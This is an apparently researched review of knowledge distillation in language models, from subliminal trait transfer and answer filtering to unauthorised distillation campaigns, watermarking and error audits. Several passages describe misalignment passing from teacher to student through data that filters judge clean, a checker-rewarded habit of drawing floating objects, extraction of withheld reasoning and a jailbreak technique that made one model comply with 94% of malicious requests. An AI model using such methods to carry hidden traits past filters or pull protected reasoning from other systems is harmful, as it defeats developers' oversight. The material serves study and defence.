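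Traits pass between different models more easily in on-policy distillation. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, including from one generation of Qwen to another. The student wrote text with no mention of animals, but the teacher's probabilities for each next token (the soft labels) still covered words such as "bear". In one pairing of two Pythia sizes, almost no transfer remained after the researchers removed animal names from the loss. Filtering the text alone doesn't prevent this kind of transfer, because the trait is partly in the soft labels.

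### What filters miss and what else might work

A content filter checks the meaning of one example at a time. In number data, the signal consists of small statistical tendencies spread over thousands of harmless examples, so there may be no single example worth removing. Filters are also unreliable on ordinary text. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a language model was given the target, such as the United Kingdom, and flagged even subtle signs of favour towards it. Students still acquired the preference from the answers that remained.

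The data can come from a source other than the teacher. Logit-linear selection takes an existing set of preference judgements and keeps those a model would agree with most if prompted to have the trait. Students trained on this subset can acquire the trait.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, examine the dataset as a whole by searching for the prompt that produced it. If a teacher wrote the data under a system prompt $s^*$, the expected loss of the same model under any other prompt $s$ is

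$$\text{loss}(s) = \text{loss}(s^*) + \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{s^*}\,\|\,p_{s}\right)$$

where $p_s$ is the model's probabilities under prompt $s$, and the KL divergence is an average over the requests. KL divergence is never negative, so no prompt can fit better than the true one. Their method first finds a string of numerical inputs that fits the data and asks the model to put it into words. It then builds up a prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the wording that predicts the data best.

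In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, the method recovered a prompt that named the teacher's animal, while seven standard methods for finding prompts never did. It also worked on some datasets from which students had failed to acquire the trait, so it can be used to detect a trait in the data before any student is trained. The theory assumes that the teacher was given a prompt and that its samples were not filtered, though the method also recovered traits from data chosen by logit-linear selection.

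Other checks use the model's gradients or weights. Hadley and Gultepe found that the gradients produced by a steered teacher's data correlate with the teacher's steering vector, which might make it possible to audit the data before training. Amjith and colleagues translated trained students' weight changes into words and identified nearly every student's trait without the training data.

Liu and colleagues tried to stop the transfer during training. They measured how far the student had moved towards a trait and added a penalty whenever it left a narrow band around its starting position:

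| Trait in the Qwen student | Before training | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% |
| Prefers owls | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Prefers whales | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |
| Prefers dogs | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% |

The penalty lowered accuracy by at most 0.14 points for the Qwen students on the number task, but by about 4 points for Llama students in the animal experiments. It also requires the developer to know which trait to measure. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* describes the same limitation in other work on mitigation and adds that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits a training run will pass on.

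A more general approach, which requires no knowledge of the trait, is to keep the student close to its original behaviour. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a KL penalty, which requires an extra pass through the model at every training step. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, a KL penalty matched the targeted penalty at suppressing malicious answers only when it lowered task accuracy by about 12 points. But Feng and colleagues found that penalties on weight changes strengthened the transfer of animal preferences, as did a stronger KL penalty when students learned from selected preference judgements.

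Choosing a teacher from a different model family than the student is the simplest precaution for number-like data, but it is less reliable for ordinary text and for soft labels. In the journal version of their study, Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations also consider where a model and its training data came from. A developer who knows that a misaligned model wrote some of the data has a reason to test the student even if the data looks clean.

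Those tests can easily miss a trait. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in replies to everyday questions. In one fully fine-tuned student, the probability of "cat" rose steadily for a thousand steps before the word began to appear in sampled answers. Tests should include open-ended questions, related traits and the system prompt used in training, and measure the student's probabilities as well as its sampled answers.

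## Experiments on choosing teachers and removing wrong answers

Correctness filtering is the usual defence against a teacher's mistakes. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) used it in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, an early version of reasoning distillation. They had GPT-3 solve problems step by step, kept the solutions that ended in the known answer, and fine-tuned much smaller models on them. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a student learns more from right answers alone than from a mixture of right and wrong ones.

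### Where filtering failed and where it worked

Guha and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers in each of three subjects. They applied a filter and trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 31,600 of the answers that passed. Two of their filters look for correct answers: one asks a GPT model to verify each answer, and the other keeps answers that agree with the majority. The rest select by features such as length, language or style. The table gives the student's average score on eight benchmarks, with standard errors of about half a point:

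| Subject of the questions | All 63,200 answers | Random half | GPT verification | Majority answer | Best other filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 42.2 | 39.8 | 40.7 | 41.3 | 42.3 |
| Mathematics | 41.9 | 41.6 | 40.0 | 41.0 | 41.1 |
| Science | 38.3 | 36.5 | 35.6 | 35.7 | 37.5 |

Training on the unfiltered data matched or beat the best filter in every subject, so Guha and colleagues left filtering out of their final recipe. But the unfiltered student had twice as much data, so a student trained on a random half is a fairer comparison. Students trained on data from the two correctness filters scored 0.9 and 1.5 points higher than that student in programming, and 0.6 to 1.6 points lower in mathematics and science. Both filters also make mistakes, so the experiment tests imperfect checking.

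In *In Good GRACEs*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on answers from 15 teachers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. They used 16 teacher answers per question. For the filtered version, they removed the wrong answers and resampled the right ones to get back to 16. The students did worse with filtering. The paper plots the difference but doesn't state its size.

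Filtering clearly helped in image generation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Practice and What to Trust*, used a teacher that reinforcement learning had made good at counting and placing objects. The student was the same image generator without that training. For each of 1,000 prompts, such as "a dog below a table", one student learned from the teacher's first image and another from the first image that passed an automated check, with up to 32 attempts. On 1,400 new prompts about positions and counts, the scores were:

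| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 56.8 |
| Teacher, one image per attempt | 85.4 |
| Student trained on first images | 84.8 |
| Student trained on checked images | 90.5 |

The check added 5.7 points, which raised the student's score above its teacher's. The gain was 8.0 points on counting, where the teacher made more mistakes, and 3.4 on positions. On a separate set of prompts, one image from a student trained this way was about as good as the best of two to four teacher images picked by the checker. On public benchmarks, checking added only 0.8 to 1.7 points, and the student still scored below the teacher. The student's images for a given prompt were also less varied than the teacher's.

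### Lost questions and lost data

Filtering out a teacher's wrong answers can remove many of the hard questions, because the teacher gets those wrong more often. Suppose half the questions are easy and the teacher solves 95% of them, but it solves only 20% of the hard half. With one answer per question, filtering cuts the share of hard questions from 50% to 17%. With up to 32 attempts per question, the teacher solves 99.9% of the hard ones at least once, so filtering removes almost no questions.

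That difference may explain much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues replaced failed images and dropped fewer than 5% of their prompts, so both students trained on nearly the same prompts. Their other experiments show that losing hard prompts hurts performance. Students trained on two sets that gave less weight to five-object prompts scored about 59% on such prompts, compared with 74% for a student trained on a set weighted towards its earlier failures. Guha and colleagues also found that hard questions help. Keeping the programming questions that a model rated hardest raised the average score from 39.7 to 43.0. In mathematics, the same rating barely helped, but keeping the questions to which a model wrote the longest answers raised the score from 35.2 to 41.9.

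The amount of data also matters. In Guha and colleagues' table, training on all the answers instead of a random half added 2.4 points in programming and 1.8 in science. This accounts for most of the unfiltered student's lead over the correctness filters in programming and much of it in science. It accounts for little of the lead in mathematics, where the extra answers added only 0.3 points and both correctness filters did worse than a random half of the same size.

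Some of the apparent harm from filtering GSM8K answers may come from repetition. Panigrahi and colleagues resampled the correct answers to keep the number fixed, which reduced their variety. If they drew with replacement, 16 draws from 16 correct answers would yield only about 10 different ones, so even a teacher that made no mistakes would lose about a third of its answers. With 8 correct answers, about 7 would remain. Panigrahi and colleagues also found that students of two of the teachers improved with more answers per question. Ho and colleagues likewise raised a student's accuracy on one arithmetic test from 33% to 53% by increasing the number of solutions per problem from 1 to as many as 64.

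A trace with a wrong final answer can still contain many sound steps, and a student might learn from those. This would explain why a random half beat the GPT-verified half in mathematics, but the loss of hard questions from the verified half would explain it equally well. None of these experiments trained on right and wrong traces for the same questions, which would be needed to distinguish between these explanations. The image results don't distinguish between them either. A picture with four cups instead of five is mostly right, but the tests scored the number of cups.

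### Right answers with bad reasoning

Filtering may also fail because it keeps traces with flawed reasoning. Ho and colleagues warn that a correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, especially when a question has few possible answers. Their teacher got 53.6% of StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions right. If it had reasoned soundly on some questions and guessed at random on the rest, only 7% of its traces would have been sound, and 87% of those that passed the filter would have been lucky guesses. Random guesses on arithmetic problems almost never pass.

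Traces that reach the right answer can still be poor training data. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from supplied documents. Training on the answers alone raised its accuracy from 34.2% to 56.2%, while training on its own traces that had reached the right answer raised it only to 42.6%. On a related benchmark, training on traces did better, with 52.1% against 47.9% for answers alone. The two training sets also differ in which questions they cover, because a model has correct traces only for questions it can already answer.

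### A teacher that sees the answer first

When a teacher can't solve a problem, developers sometimes put the right answer in the prompt and ask for reasoning that leads to it. The resulting traces pass any check of the final answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how training on these traces affects a student.

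Lee and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as both teacher and student. The model solved the same problems under two prompts, one with only the problem and one that also gave the answer and asked for reasoning that leads to it. They kept the 935 problems for which both prompts had produced a correct final answer, then trained one copy of the model on each set of traces with identical settings. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the copy trained on traces written without the answer scored 95.1%, and the other scored 78.9%. The model had scored 95.2% before training, so the 16.2-point gap is almost entirely damage from training on the traces written with the answer given.

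Training on answer-shown traces lowered scores more on harder problems, from no drop on the easiest MATH-500 problems to 27.2 points on the AIME. Scores fell partly because the student sometimes failed to finish. It gave no usable answer to 7.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the student trained on answer-hidden traces. The shorter length of the answer-shown traces doesn't explain the drop. When Lee and colleagues cut the answer-hidden traces to the same lengths, the student trained on them still scored 95.0%.

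The likely reason is that a model given the answer doesn't need to work it out. It can state the answer early and then justify it, which doesn't help a student model solve problems without being given the answer. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of traces when it was shown to the model, compared with 26.6% when it was hidden.

### Which traces carry the damage

In what they call the carrier experiment, Lee and colleagues split the 935 answer-shown traces into those that stated the answer in the first fifth and the rest, and trained a student on each group. The problems in the two groups might differ in difficulty, so they also trained two students on the answer-hidden traces for the same problems. These are the MATH-500 scores from one set of runs:

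| Problems | Answer shown | Answer hidden | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 438 whose answer-shown trace states the answer early | 64.2 | 94.0 | 29.8 |
| 497 others | 86.2 | 94.8 | 8.6 |

The early-answer traces did 21.2 points more damage than the others, or 16.9 points on average over three sets of runs, so discarding them would partly fix the problem. In a second test, which narrowed the cause further, the researchers deleted the line that first stated the answer, typically 1.4% of the text, from each of the 438 early traces. The student's score rose from 64.2 to 88.8.

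Stating an answer early seems to be harmful only when the model hasn't worked it out. Nearly half of the answer-hidden traces for the same 438 problems also gave the answer in the first fifth, and the student trained on them scored 94.0.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When Lee and colleagues left the answer visible but told the teacher to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end, the student scored 90.7%, recovering 11.8 of the 16.2 points lost. Two more neutral instructions did better, with losses of 1.3 and 0.7 points. Hiding the answer avoids the loss altogether, but produces no traces for problems the teacher can't solve.

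Adding such traces can be worse than leaving the hard problems out. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own correct traces, then added traces generated with the answer shown for the problems it had failed. Adding them lowered its score from 95.2% to 91.2%.

On question answering, by contrast, Li and colleagues found that a similar method that shows the answer beat the model's unmodified correct traces on three of four benchmarks, including MuSiQue (51.0% against 42.6%). The prompt already contained the facts needed for those questions, so the model mostly had to connect them, and seeing the answer may help show which facts matter. Lee and colleagues also found no clear loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. The damage may be limited to tasks in which the student has to search for a solution.

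### Comparing teachers before training

The choice of teacher made a larger difference than most filters in Guha and colleagues' experiments. They compared three teachers on the same questions, and QwQ-32B produced the best student on average in all three subjects. DeepSeek-R1 was the second-best teacher, although it was the stronger model on average and beat QwQ by 23% on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance questions. QwQ's students led R1's by 1.9 or 6.2 points in programming and by 2.6 or 3.6 in mathematics, because the paper gives two sets of scores for R1's students.

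The best teacher also depended on the benchmark. When the training questions were about science, QwQ's student was 3.2 points ahead across all eight benchmarks, but slightly behind R1's student on the science benchmarks.

A teacher's own accuracy is thus an unreliable guide, as the capacity gap would suggest, and training a student with every candidate is expensive. Panigrahi and colleagues' GRACE score estimates how well a teacher suits a particular student from a small sample of the teacher's answers:

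1. Collect four answers from the teacher to each of 512 questions.
2. Compute the gradient that each answer would produce in the untrained student, compress it to 512 numbers, and scale it up for longer answers, whose average gradients tend to be smaller.
3. Split the questions into ten parts. For each part, use the other nine to measure how common each gradient direction is.
4. Average the squared size of the gradients in each part, with extra weight on rare directions.

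In symbols, with $h_j$ for the gradient from answer $j$ and $n$ for the number of answers, the score is

$$\text{GRACE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j^\top M_{-j}^{-1}\, h_j$$

The matrix $M_{-j}$ records how common each direction is in the nine parts that don't contain answer $j$, after scaling every gradient there to length 1. A small constant keeps the matrix invertible. Suppose there are only two directions, and 90% of the other gradients' squared length lies along the first. Ignoring that constant, a gradient of length 1 along the first direction contributes $1/0.9$, or about 1.1, and one along the second contributes $1/0.1$, or 10.

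A low score is good because it means that the teacher's answers require small changes to the student and that no small group of answers pulls the student in unusual directions. Computing the score took about ten minutes per teacher on one graphics processor, and it requires neither reference labels nor the teacher's probabilities.

Panigrahi and colleagues tested the score with 15 teachers, most of them at eight temperatures each. The table shows how well it ranked the trained students, and how far the student of the chosen teacher fell short of the best student:

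| Student and task | Rank correlation of GRACE with student accuracy | Shortfall, teacher chosen by GRACE | Shortfall, most accurate teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.3 points | 7.7 points |
| Llama, 3 billion, competition mathematics | 0.88 | 3.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Llama, 1 billion, ARC science questions | 0.56 | 1.5 points | 2.4 points |

The teacher's accuracy correlated with the student's at only 0.11 on GSM8K, but at 0.82 on ARC, where it ranked students better than GRACE did. On competition mathematics, gradient size alone predicted student accuracy as well as GRACE did. The many teacher–temperature pairs come from only 15 models, so they are not fully independent evidence.

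For two Qwen teachers, using GRACE to choose the temperature gave 0.9 and 0.5, close to the best settings of 0.8 and 0.4. But GRACE doesn't measure correctness, and Panigrahi and colleagues warn that a teacher that repeats itself could get a deceptively good score, because repeated text is easy to predict and produces small gradients. Their theory doesn't fully explain why the score works, because it concerns a single training step and the student's loss, and the loss after training predicted accuracy poorly.

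Lee and colleagues propose a narrower screening measure for teachers that will see the answers. They measure how much the share of traces that state the answer early increases when the prompt includes the answer. For Qwen3-8B, the increase was 20.8 points. Measuring it takes a small sample of traces under each prompt and no training. Across eight models from four families, the increase correlated at 0.96 with the accuracy later lost. Before training one NVIDIA model, they predicted a loss of 17.4 points, and the observed loss was 17.6. In their worst prediction, they expected a loss of 24.4 points and observed 29.8.

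With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.79. Lee and colleagues left out a ninth model, which had the largest increase, because it stopped producing usable answers after either kind of training. In most of these tests, the teacher was also the student. When two other models wrote the traces for Qwen3-8B, showing those models the answers lowered the student's score by 14.8 and 10.2 points, so the damage also passes from one model to another.

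### What each check lets through

An exact-answer check does not filter out lucky guesses, reasoning written backwards from a known answer, or unwanted habits. These habits include hidden traits, such as the misalignment that Cloud and colleagues passed from teacher to student through correct mathematical traces.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs, so they miss mistakes that appear only on other inputs. They also can't detect whether the teacher was shown the answer before writing its reasoning. Lee and colleagues repeated their experiment with 379 programming problems, showing the teacher a reference solution and keeping only programs that passed every test. The student's pass rate on new problems was 58.8%, compared with 68.3% when the teacher hadn't seen the solution.

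A formal proof checker, such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. But it can't confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a translation that overlooks this can turn a problem into a different one that happens to be provable. The checker also doesn't verify any plain-language explanation that comes with the proof, so a student trained on that explanation could still learn faulty reasoning.

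Model judges can make the same mistakes as the teacher. The checker in Wang and colleagues' image experiment finds objects with a trained detector and compares the centres of the boxes around them, so it accepts a cup floating above a table as being "on top of" the table. The teacher's reinforcement learning had rewarded images that met a similar rule, and the teacher often drew floating objects. The researchers had Google's Gemini inspect 119 "on top of" images that the checker had accepted, and it flagged 40 as showing floating objects.

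The students learned to draw floating objects too. Replacing the box rule with a requirement that Gemini confirm contact raised their accuracy on prompts about touching objects from 84.2% to 89.9%. The box checker did no harm with a different teacher that rarely drew floating objects. To measure the effect of the flawed images directly, Wang and colleagues put floating objects back into 98 of the 1,000 training images. Accuracy on touching objects fell from 89.9% to 76.1%, while the score on the 1,400 position and counting prompts changed by no more than a point.

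## What released models and company reports show

Developers of large models use teachers on a scale that few experiments reach, and some describe the process in their technical reports. These reports are good evidence of what developers do, but weaker evidence of what a teacher contributed, because measuring that contribution requires a comparison with the same model trained without the teacher.

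### From one teacher to many

DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 compares training on a teacher's outputs with reinforcement learning. The company fine-tuned six existing Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1. These students were trained only on the text of the examples. The student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with a long run of reinforcement learning and no teacher scored 47.0%.

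Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 similarly compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. The student, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on teacher-written text, started at 55.0% on the same contest. On-policy distillation raised its score to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning raised it to 67.6% in 17,920. The 1,800 hours exclude training the teacher, a larger Qwen3 model that Alibaba had built anyway. Distillation also raised the share of problems the student solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, or one more problem out of 30. Nearly all the gain therefore came from more reliably solving problems the student could already solve sometimes.

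In both cases, a large general model taught smaller ones. In several 2026 reports, the developer instead trains separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming, then has them all teach one student. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this approach, as do *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026), both on South Korean models, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) covers an earlier example, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash.

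| Student | Teachers | What the teacher provides at each token |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Specialists by subject | A reward, which training can mix with a reward for the final outcome |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
| Motif 3 | Seven specialists | The probability of the token the student wrote |
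| Beam | One expert in reasoning and agent tasks, one in helpfulness and safety | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary |

GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, uses a variant in which the teachers are copies of the model saved at earlier training stages. These copies restore skills that later stages had weakened.

A routing rule decides which specialist scores which answer, usually by subject. The Solar developers couldn't fit twelve teachers on their processors at once, so they kept one loaded and swapped in others as needed. DeepSeek argues that scoring every token in the vocabulary gives steadier gradients and a more faithful copy of the teacher. The Motif developers could also have scored the whole vocabulary but chose to score only the token the student wrote.

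Two of these recipes do not correct the teacher's mistakes during the merge. The Motif developers switched off the programs that check answers, and Solar Open 2 was trained at this stage only to reduce its divergence from the teacher. Any checking happened earlier, while the specialists were being trained. A specialist that had learned to satisfy a flawed checker would pass that habit on to the student, and nothing in the final stage would correct it. When the specialists and the student come from the same base model, the merge also meets the main condition for passing on hidden traits.

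According to DeepSeek, distillation from specialists practically avoids the loss of performance that is common when developers average the specialists' weights or train one model on a mixture of rewards. Song and Zheng are more cautious, and note that specialists that work well on their own don't automatically produce a student with all their strengths. Comparing the student with each specialist on that specialist's own subject is therefore useful, because a high overall score could hide a subject in which the student does worse than the specialist.

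### Distillation without permission

Outsiders can also use a company's model as a teacher against its wishes. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies on politically sensitive subjects |
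| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, tool use, programming, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, tool use |

The numbers for Moonshot and MiniMax are large compared with the 800,000 examples used to train DeepSeek's own distilled models. But exchanges and examples are different units, since an agent may need dozens of exchanges for one programming task.

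DeepSeek's requests were fewer but more varied in purpose. Some had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and the grades could serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. Others asked it to reword sensitive political questions to get past censorship. Anthropic thinks this was probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from those subjects. A student trained on such replies would acquire a behaviour that Claude displayed only because the prompt asked for it, so an audit of Claude's ordinary answers would not have predicted the student's behaviour.

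Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attributions, which it based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Its best evidence of what a campaign was for concerns MiniMax. Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

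OpenAI made a similar accusation on September 30, 2026, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The campaign aimed to obtain the reasoning that OpenAI's models write but the company withholds. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when it stopped the activity. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but wasn't sure that all of it was connected. OpenAI published no evidence for the attribution and told CyberScoop it was withholding further details for security reasons.

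eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* describes a joint advisory of September 8, 2026, in which three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of collecting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies stressed that distillation itself is a legitimate technique. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* covers two earlier complaints: Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to the US Congress.

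The accused companies have said little in the coverage of these reports. None of the three companies Anthropic named had responded publicly or replied to journalists when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. CyberScoop had asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's claim. In the 2025 *Nature* version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek said that the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately added synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pretraining. That statement doesn't cover Claude or later stages of training.

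### How much the withheld reasoning is worth

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new safeguards had cut the amount of data that distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. The wording of *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, makes clear that the reduction is in reasoning tokens. Distillers may still be collecting many final answers, and a company can count only the extraction it recognises.

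OpenAI tested its defences internally by trying to extract protected reasoning from its models. The attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) takes these results from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20.

Anthropic and OpenAI both concentrate on reasoning because students learn more from full reasoning traces than from summaries. Anthropic trained students on the output of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. Students trained on full traces scored 80.4% and those trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the October announcement. OpenAI also found that students trained on exact traces did better than those trained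 on summaries at programming and defensive security tasks.

The 8.6-point gap measures how much a distiller loses when the full traces are withheld. The gain from training on the summaries has to be measured against the student's score before training. Withholding traces may also stop working before long. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which students recovered much of the benefit of the original traces without access to them.

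The defences also have drawbacks for legitimate users. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an autonomous process is going wrong. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers.

### Whether safeguards survive

Anthropic's main safety argument in its February post was that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Part of this is true almost by definition, because some safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, are separate systems that a student can't acquire by training on text.

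Refusals are different because the teacher writes them, so a student can copy them, but whether it does depends on the prompts. Most of the traffic Anthropic described was aimed at programming and tool use, where a teacher rarely has reason to refuse, and a developer who kept only successful answers would discard any refusals. Beam's design is consistent with this. Its developers used a separate teacher for safety, which they would have little need for if the student learned safe behaviour along with the agent skills.

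In the 2023 ChatGPT imitation experiments, Gudibande and colleagues found that safety behaviour can transfer. Base models trained on more of ChatGPT's answers wrote less toxic text in response to prompts chosen to provoke it, because they had learned to decline as ChatGPT did. These models had no earlier safety training, and their data came mostly from ordinary users' conversations, which presumably included some refusals.

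A safety-trained student can become less safe after distillation. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou et al., 2025) found that a Llama model DeepSeek had distilled from R1 was less safe than the safety-trained Llama model it was made from. DeepSeek owned R1, so unauthorised distillation doesn't explain the loss. The cause could be R1's own weaker safeguards or long fine-tuning on any reasoning data, and the comparison can't distinguish between them.

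The most widely cited government figures come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2025, it reported that R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round refusals, compared with 8% for the US models it tested. The difference reflects everything the developers did differently, including how much safety training each carried out, so it doesn't show whether training on an American model's output contributed.

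Anthropic's October claim is easier to support than its February one. In October, Anthropic said that distilled models have in practice been released without safeguards in proportion to their abilities, and gave Zhipu as an example of a company that copied US models' cybersecurity skills. Testing the released models can confirm or refute this, because it is a claim about what developers chose to release. The February claim, that distillation itself causes the loss of safeguards, needs an experiment. Researchers would train two copies of one safety-trained model on the same harmless prompts, one with the teacher's answers and the other with answers from a different source, and measure refusals before and after training.

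### Signs that a model was distilled

People outside a company have three kinds of evidence about whether it trained a model on another model's outputs. The weakest is a model misidentifying itself, for example when another developer's model says it is ChatGPT. Training directly on ChatGPT's answers could cause this, but so could training on the many web pages that quote them, as DeepSeek's account of its pretraining data implies.

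Shared quirks of wording or format are somewhat better evidence. Gudibande and colleagues had the base models for comparison, so they could attribute their students' ChatGPT-like lists to training on ChatGPT. With a released model, the same habits may come from public datasets that both developers used, or from people who prefer the same style of answer.

Watermarks are the strongest evidence that a model was trained on another model's outputs. A language model normally picks each token by a random draw. A watermarked model instead computes the draw from a secret key and the preceding text. The probabilities stay the same, so readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can test whether a long text follows the watermark's pattern. Students trained on watermarked text pick up a faint version of that pattern.

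The older way of finding this trace counts the tokens that the key favours in the suspect model's text. It works only where the same short contexts recur, and it loses most of its power if the distiller sampled the teacher at a low temperature. Chang and colleagues, at Meta, devised a test that compares texts by how they would change a third model:

1. Collect the suspect's answers to questions in one subject, such as mathematics.
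2. Have the teacher answer similar questions under the real key and under many decoy keys that it has never used with customers.
3. For each set of answers, compute the average gradient it would produce in a small, fixed model. Remove the directions that undistilled models have in common, since these reflect the subject and not the key.
4. Rank the keys by how closely their gradients match the suspect's.

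If the suspect never trained on watermarked text, the real key is no more likely than any decoy to come first. With $M$ decoys, of which $b$ match at least as well as the real key, the probability of a result this good by chance is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{M + 1}$$

A false-positive rate of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 decoys. At that rate, on 1,200 students distilled from one teacher's mathematical reasoning, the two tests detected these shares:

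| Tokens in the watermark's window | Older test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 79% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 45% |

A positive result is much more informative than a negative one. Suppose 20 of 100 suspect models are distilled and the watermark uses the three-token window. The new test would flag about 9 of the 20 distilled models and probably none of the other 80. Of the roughly 91 models it didn't flag, about 11 would be distilled.

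Neither compressing the student nor giving it further reinforcement learning removed the watermark signal. Further training on unwatermarked text weakened the signal in the student's output, but anyone who could inspect the weights could still find it easily. The largest student had 8.2 billion parameters, and in the main test the students had trained directly on the teacher's traces. The signal might be fainter in a frontier model trained on such traces mixed into a much larger body of data.

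Watermarks also can't settle the older disputes. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026, months after it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A detected watermark shows that the student trained on the teacher's text, but not how the developer obtained it. Users publish a lot of model output, and a developer could collect it from the web without knowing its source.

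The teacher's owner also sees only part of what happened. Anthropic can see who sent 13 million requests and what they asked for, but not which replies were used in training or what they added to the resulting model. Only the accused developer has the training data and could train a second copy of the model without the disputed part.

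## Measuring a teacher's error before training

A developer can measure a teacher's error rate before any of its mistakes reach a student. The basic audit has four steps:

1. Define what counts as an error.
2. Draw a random sample from the inputs the teacher will label, and run the teacher on it with the prompt and temperature planned for the full run.
3. Get a reference label for each sampled input, from someone who hasn't seen the teacher's answer.
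4. Count the disagreements and work out how high the true error rate could plausibly be.

The definition of the reference label can considerably change the measured error. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared models' scores for learners' essays with human raters' scores. Their reference label was the raters' average, rounded to a whole level, and 46.8% of the averages fell exactly halfway between two levels. On average, one model's scores were 0.46 levels too low when they rounded halves up, but almost exactly right when they rounded halves down.

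### How many checks an audit needs

If a teacher's true error rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ random checks find no errors is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no errors in 300 checks, the true rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean checks. If the audit does find errors, the bound is the highest rate that would still produce so few of them 5% of the time:

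| Observed error rate | Bound after 300 checks | Bound after 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| 3% | 5.2% | 3.6% |

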